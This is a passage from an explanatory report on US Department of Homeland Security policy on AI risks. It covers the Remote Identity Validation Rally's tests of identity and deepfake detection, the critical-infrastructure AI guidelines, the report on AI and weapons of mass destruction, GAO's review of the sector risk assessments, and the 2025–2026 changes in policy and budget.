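S&T has put its own testing effort into identity fraud. Someone who opens an account on a phone often has to photograph an identity card and take a selfie. Software then checks whether the card is genuine, whether the face matches it, and whether a live person is in front of the camera. The Remote Identity Validation Rally, which S&T runs at a test facility in Maryland, measures how well commercial products perform each check. The rally followed a demonstration that ended in 2024. S&T wants it to help companies improve their products and to inform standards and certification, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of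 RIVR*.

Face matching had the best results in the 2025 series. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten of 16 systems met all of S&T's minimum thresholds. But the median system wrongly accepted impostors 11 times as often when they were demographically similar to the cardholder. That case is more realistic, because a thief with several stolen licenses can choose the one that looks most like him.

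Six of the seven document-checking systems S&T tested rejected too many real cards, accepted too many fakes, or both. The tests used Maryland and California cards and fakes from a DHS investigations laboratory. One system rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Another rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes.

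Checks for a live person fell in between. Only four of 18 systems met S&T's limit on missed attacks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that the company Paravision's system missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest users. Another system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of honest users.

That last figure matters because most people who take these checks are honest. Suppose an agency runs 1,000,000 checks, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its detector catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 2% of honest users. It would catch 950 frauds and flag 19,980 honest users. Only about 4.5% of the people flagged would be frauds, so an investigator would clear roughly 21 honest people for each fraud found. With Paravision's error rates, the detector would catch 983 frauds and flag up to 4,995 honest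 users, so at least about one flag in six would be correct.

Suppose the agency in this example gives everyone flagged by the first detector a second check with the same error rates, and the two make their mistakes independently. About 902 frauds and 400 honest people fail both, so nearly 70% of the remaining flags are right, but missed frauds rise from 50 to about 98. Independence is also a strong assumption, since a deepfake good enough to fool one face checker may well fool another. A second check of a different kind, such as a phone call or a look at the applicant's records, would probably help more.

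In September 2026, S&T expanded the Rally to explicitly cover AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Companies can apply for tests of document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and for a new program to share deepfake data, according to Newsroom America. The sharing could matter as much as the tests, because detectors may miss kinds of fakes they have not been exposed to. For the document tests, S&T photographs genuine and counterfeit cards with smartphones and independently measures each product's errors (Singal, 2026, *Inside DHS's RIVR*).

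Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, has begun to accept mobile driver's licenses and is expanding its cryptographic, biometric and device checks, according to Kimery (2026), in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*. Checking a mobile license depends less on judging pictures because the license carries a digital signature from the issuing state, which a forger can't reproduce by making a better image. The service still has to establish that the person holding the phone owns the license.

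## What the department did after the study

Most of what DHS did next followed from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, shortly before the study came out. The order required the federal agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to send DHS an assessment of AI risks in each sector within 90 days. DHS then had until late April 2024 to issue safety guidelines for the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure. The order also required a report on whether AI could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

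### Guidelines for critical infrastructure

DHS (2024) announced the guidelines on April 29, 2024. CISA led the work, which covers all 16 sectors that the government counts as critical, from dams to banking. The guidelines sort AI risks into three categories, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes:

- attacks using AI, such as a more persuasive attempt to trick an employee into giving up a password;
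- attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure;
- failures in the design or implementation of AI.

The first two correspond to the two meanings of adversarial AI, but the third can occur without an adversary. *Security snippets*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, gives examples including poor maintenance, statistical bias, and staff who rely on an AI tool too much or too little.

Suppose a power company uses AI to forecast demand and schedule its generators. An intruder might use a chatbot to write an email that tricks a control-room engineer into revealing a password. This attack would work just as well if the company made its forecasts by hand. Someone else might tamper with smart-meter readings so that the software underestimates demand. The software might also underestimate demand without an attack, because its developers trained it on mild summers and this one is hot.

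If demand is 10,000 megawatts and the forecast is 4% too low, the company is 400 megawatts short. A reserve of 500 megawatts covers that gap, whether a heat wave or an attack caused it. But an attacker who knows the size of the reserve can aim for an error of 6%, or 600 megawatts, to exceed it. A safety margin based on past accidents may therefore be too small for attacks.

The guidelines take their four-part plan of govern, map, measure and manage from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* explains each part. The power company would govern by making a named executive answerable for the forecasting software. It would map the risk by working out which decisions depend on the forecast and what happens if the forecast is wrong. To measure the risk, engineers would track errors and test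 the software with false meter readings. They would manage it by acting on the worst problems first, perhaps by requiring an operator's approval for any large change in the schedule.

The sector agencies had reported more than 150 beneficial uses of AI. Most were predictive and supported work that was already partly automated. Industrial Cyber quotes the guidelines' warning that generative AI "may shift that dynamic" in later assessments.

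### AI and weapons of mass destruction

DHS finished its report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in the same month but did not publish it until June 21, 2024, as MeriTalk reported. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 24-page document. The office was mainly concerned that publicly available AI tools could give more people the knowledge to design and deliver chemical and biological weapons.

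Making a weapon takes more than knowledge, and access to a laboratory remained an obstacle. However, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office warned that "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, might let someone get around this, possibly under a false name. It also found gaps in the existing rules on biological and chemical security, and AI could make those gaps more dangerous.

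The office recommended closer oversight of remote-controlled labs and guidance on keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of the public material that developers use to train language models. For specialized biological design tools, it wanted "granular release practices", meaning developers would decide separately how widely to share the source code and the details of the trained model. Nextgov also mentions internal testing by teams who play the attacker and protection for people who report weaknesses.

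Some chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates and produced made-up information, according to Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity*, though the office expected them to become more accurate. The office also wanted AI tools that could trace an attack to its source or spot early signs of one. The report's recommendations were not binding, but a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would look for ways to carry them out through existing federal groups.

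### The November 2024 framework

A power company may buy its forecasting software from one firm and run it on another firm's computers, so it may be unclear who should prevent an attack. DHS addressed this in its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* of November 14, 2024. According to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), the framework covers cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. An advisory board of company executives, officials, academics and civil rights leaders, which DHS had set up that April, helped develop the framework.

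According to Government Technology, the role of public bodies is to promote responsible use, support standards and work with other countries. The framework consists of recommendations that developers are not required to follow. Secretary Mayorkas said it would do a lot for safety "if widely adopted".

### The Government Accountability Office's review

The guidelines drew on the sector assessments that agencies had sent to DHS by January 2024. GAO examined all 17, which came from nine agencies and covered the 16 sectors and election infrastructure. It compared each with six steps it had drawn from federal guidance and checked with experts. Because the assessments may be sensitive, GAO did not identify which sectors had which gaps.

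| Step | Assessments that did it fully (of 17) | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | Two left out some elements |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | Nothing |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Only one gave the likelihood of the risks |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did not address this step |
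| Match those ways to the risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

The agencies knew where their sectors used AI and could name sensible precautions, such as backup systems and checks on training data, but they had no way to decide which to pay for first.

The power company example shows why likelihood matters. Suppose a successful attack on its meters would cost $500 million and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, for an expected loss of $5 million a year. Suppose ordinary forecasting failures cost $20 million each and happen every other year, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. One attack would cost 25 times as much as one ordinary failure, but the ordinary failures cost twice as much per year on average. The company might still worry more about the attack, since a single $500 million loss could ruin it, but it needs to know both the harm and the likelihood to decide.

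Agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on a technology that kept changing. CISA officials also cited the lack of historical data. That is a fair point, because nobody can calculate the yearly chance of an attack that has hardly ever happened. But a rough ranking or a range from a panel of experts would still have been more useful than no estimate.

DHS was also partly responsible, because most agencies followed its template, which left out the likelihood of each risk, the overall level of risk and the link between risks and precautions. CISA supplied the template only in December 2023, and the assessments were due on January 29.

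In August 2024, CISA issued a better template, in which it asked agencies to match precautions to particular uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. CISA officials said that the November framework addressed the size of the possible harm but not its likelihood.

In December 2024, GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix the remaining gaps in its guidance and share the result with every sector agency. DHS agreed and promised new guidance by March 31, 2025, but missed that date. According to GAO, the recommendation was still open in February 2026, and DHS expected to complete it by March 31, 2027.

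### What changed in 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, days before the second round of sector assessments was due. The agencies no longer had to assess AI risks every year, but a 2021 law still required them to assess risks to their sectors in general.

A second order, in March 2025, delayed DHS's response to GAO. The order began a review of federal policy on preparedness and infrastructure, and DHS paused work under an April 2024 presidential memorandum on how agencies should manage infrastructure risks. DHS told GAO that it did not expect final instructions from the review until June 2026, and that agencies would then need more time to carry them out.

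In its AI Action Plan, released in the summer of 2025, the new administration also warned that using AI in infrastructure exposes the AI systems to "adversarial threats", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The plan recommended that DHS set up an AI information sharing and analysis center, where companies and the government could warn each other about attacks. If one power company found false meter readings, for example, others could check their own. The center was still in development in February 2026, partly because officials did not want to duplicate private groups' existing work, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

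CISA had fewer people to do such work. It lost roughly a third of its staff after the start of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), and the president's next budget proposed cutting as many as 766 more jobs. Its acting director, however, told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles. In November 2026, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* reported that public discussion of the new task force had left CISA out. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

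The weapons office may move as well. The 2027 budget proposal would place it inside CISA and transfer much of its radiation detection work to Customs and Border Protection, according to the consulting firm CT Strategies.

In September 2025, CISA still listed the Biden-era S&T study and November 2024 framework among its partners' publications. It also still listed Executive Order 14110, which Trump had revoked eight months earlier, so being listed does not show that a document is still policy.

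DHS's rules for its own use of AI changed less than its work with infrastructure. A revised directive took effect in September 2026, and *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) found it mostly in line with the 2025 version. The directive still bans using AI for improper large-scale surveillance, but the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including the bans, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a waiver needs no independent review and never expires.

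The directive also tells DHS to share its custom-built models across the government and to publish AI code as open-source software. Bowman welcomed the openness but worried that one agency would reuse a model that another had reviewed for a different purpose. Releasing a model's parameters along with the code would also weaken security by making evasion easier.

### S&T's priorities in 2026

Pedro Allende has replaced Kusnezov as head of S&T. Julie Brewer has been deputy under secretary since 2023. Wilkinson reported that in September 2026 Brewer and two colleagues described biosurveillance, the detection of biological, chemical and agricultural threats, as one of the directorate's top three priorities. "We're going to be making large investments in this space," Brewer said.

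S&T already tests detectors in the New York subway, where Brewer said a station may have about 16 technologies on trial. It is considering expanding to Austin, Miami and Seattle, and plans to hire staff for the work. That month it also opened a prize competition for algorithms that detect and identify biological threats (Camden, 2026, *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*). These projects use AI mainly for defense, much as the weapons office had suggested in 2024. Samuel Howerton, S&T's chief scientist, said he regularly thought about biological agents escaping through malice or scientists' carelessness.

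AI security has a smaller place in the budget. For 2027 the administration requested $73.9 million for S&T's research on cybersecurity, infrastructure and national resilience, according to GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights*, and AI security is only one part of that. GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities* puts the request for the whole directorate at $754 million. Even if all the research money went to AI security, it would be just under 10% of the total. The true share is probably well below that, although related projects, such as the Rally's tests of deepfake detection, may come under other headings. Brewer gave no figure for the biosurveillance plans, so the two can't be compared in dollars.

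### The study's influence

The April 2024 guidelines came out about four months after the S&T study and covered both kinds of adversarial AI, but the study may not be the source of their three categories. CISA was already using those categories in guidance it issued in December 2023, about when the study appeared. CISA told GAO that this guidance grew out of a workshop it held with the sector agencies on November 6. The categories could have come from S&T only if the two organizations had shared ideas or drafts before the study was public. They may well have done so, but DHS had also treated attacks on AI and hostile uses of AI as separate dangers since its 2020 strategy, and CISA could have taken the distinction from there.

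GAO traced the guidelines to CISA's analysis of the sector assessments and to existing government policy. Neither GAO's review, DHS's announcement of the guidelines, nor Industrial Cyber's long account of them mentions the study. The only explicit citation found is in CISA's list of publications. The lack of other citations is weak evidence against influence, since auditors and reporters seldom reproduce a document's full reference list, and a study meant for the department's own planners could affect a budget or a research program without being cited publicly.

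Kusnezov links the study more directly to the January 2025 report on digital forgeries. He ran S&T when it produced the study and later led the report, so he could have used ideas from the study in it, but the available accounts of the report contain no record that he did.
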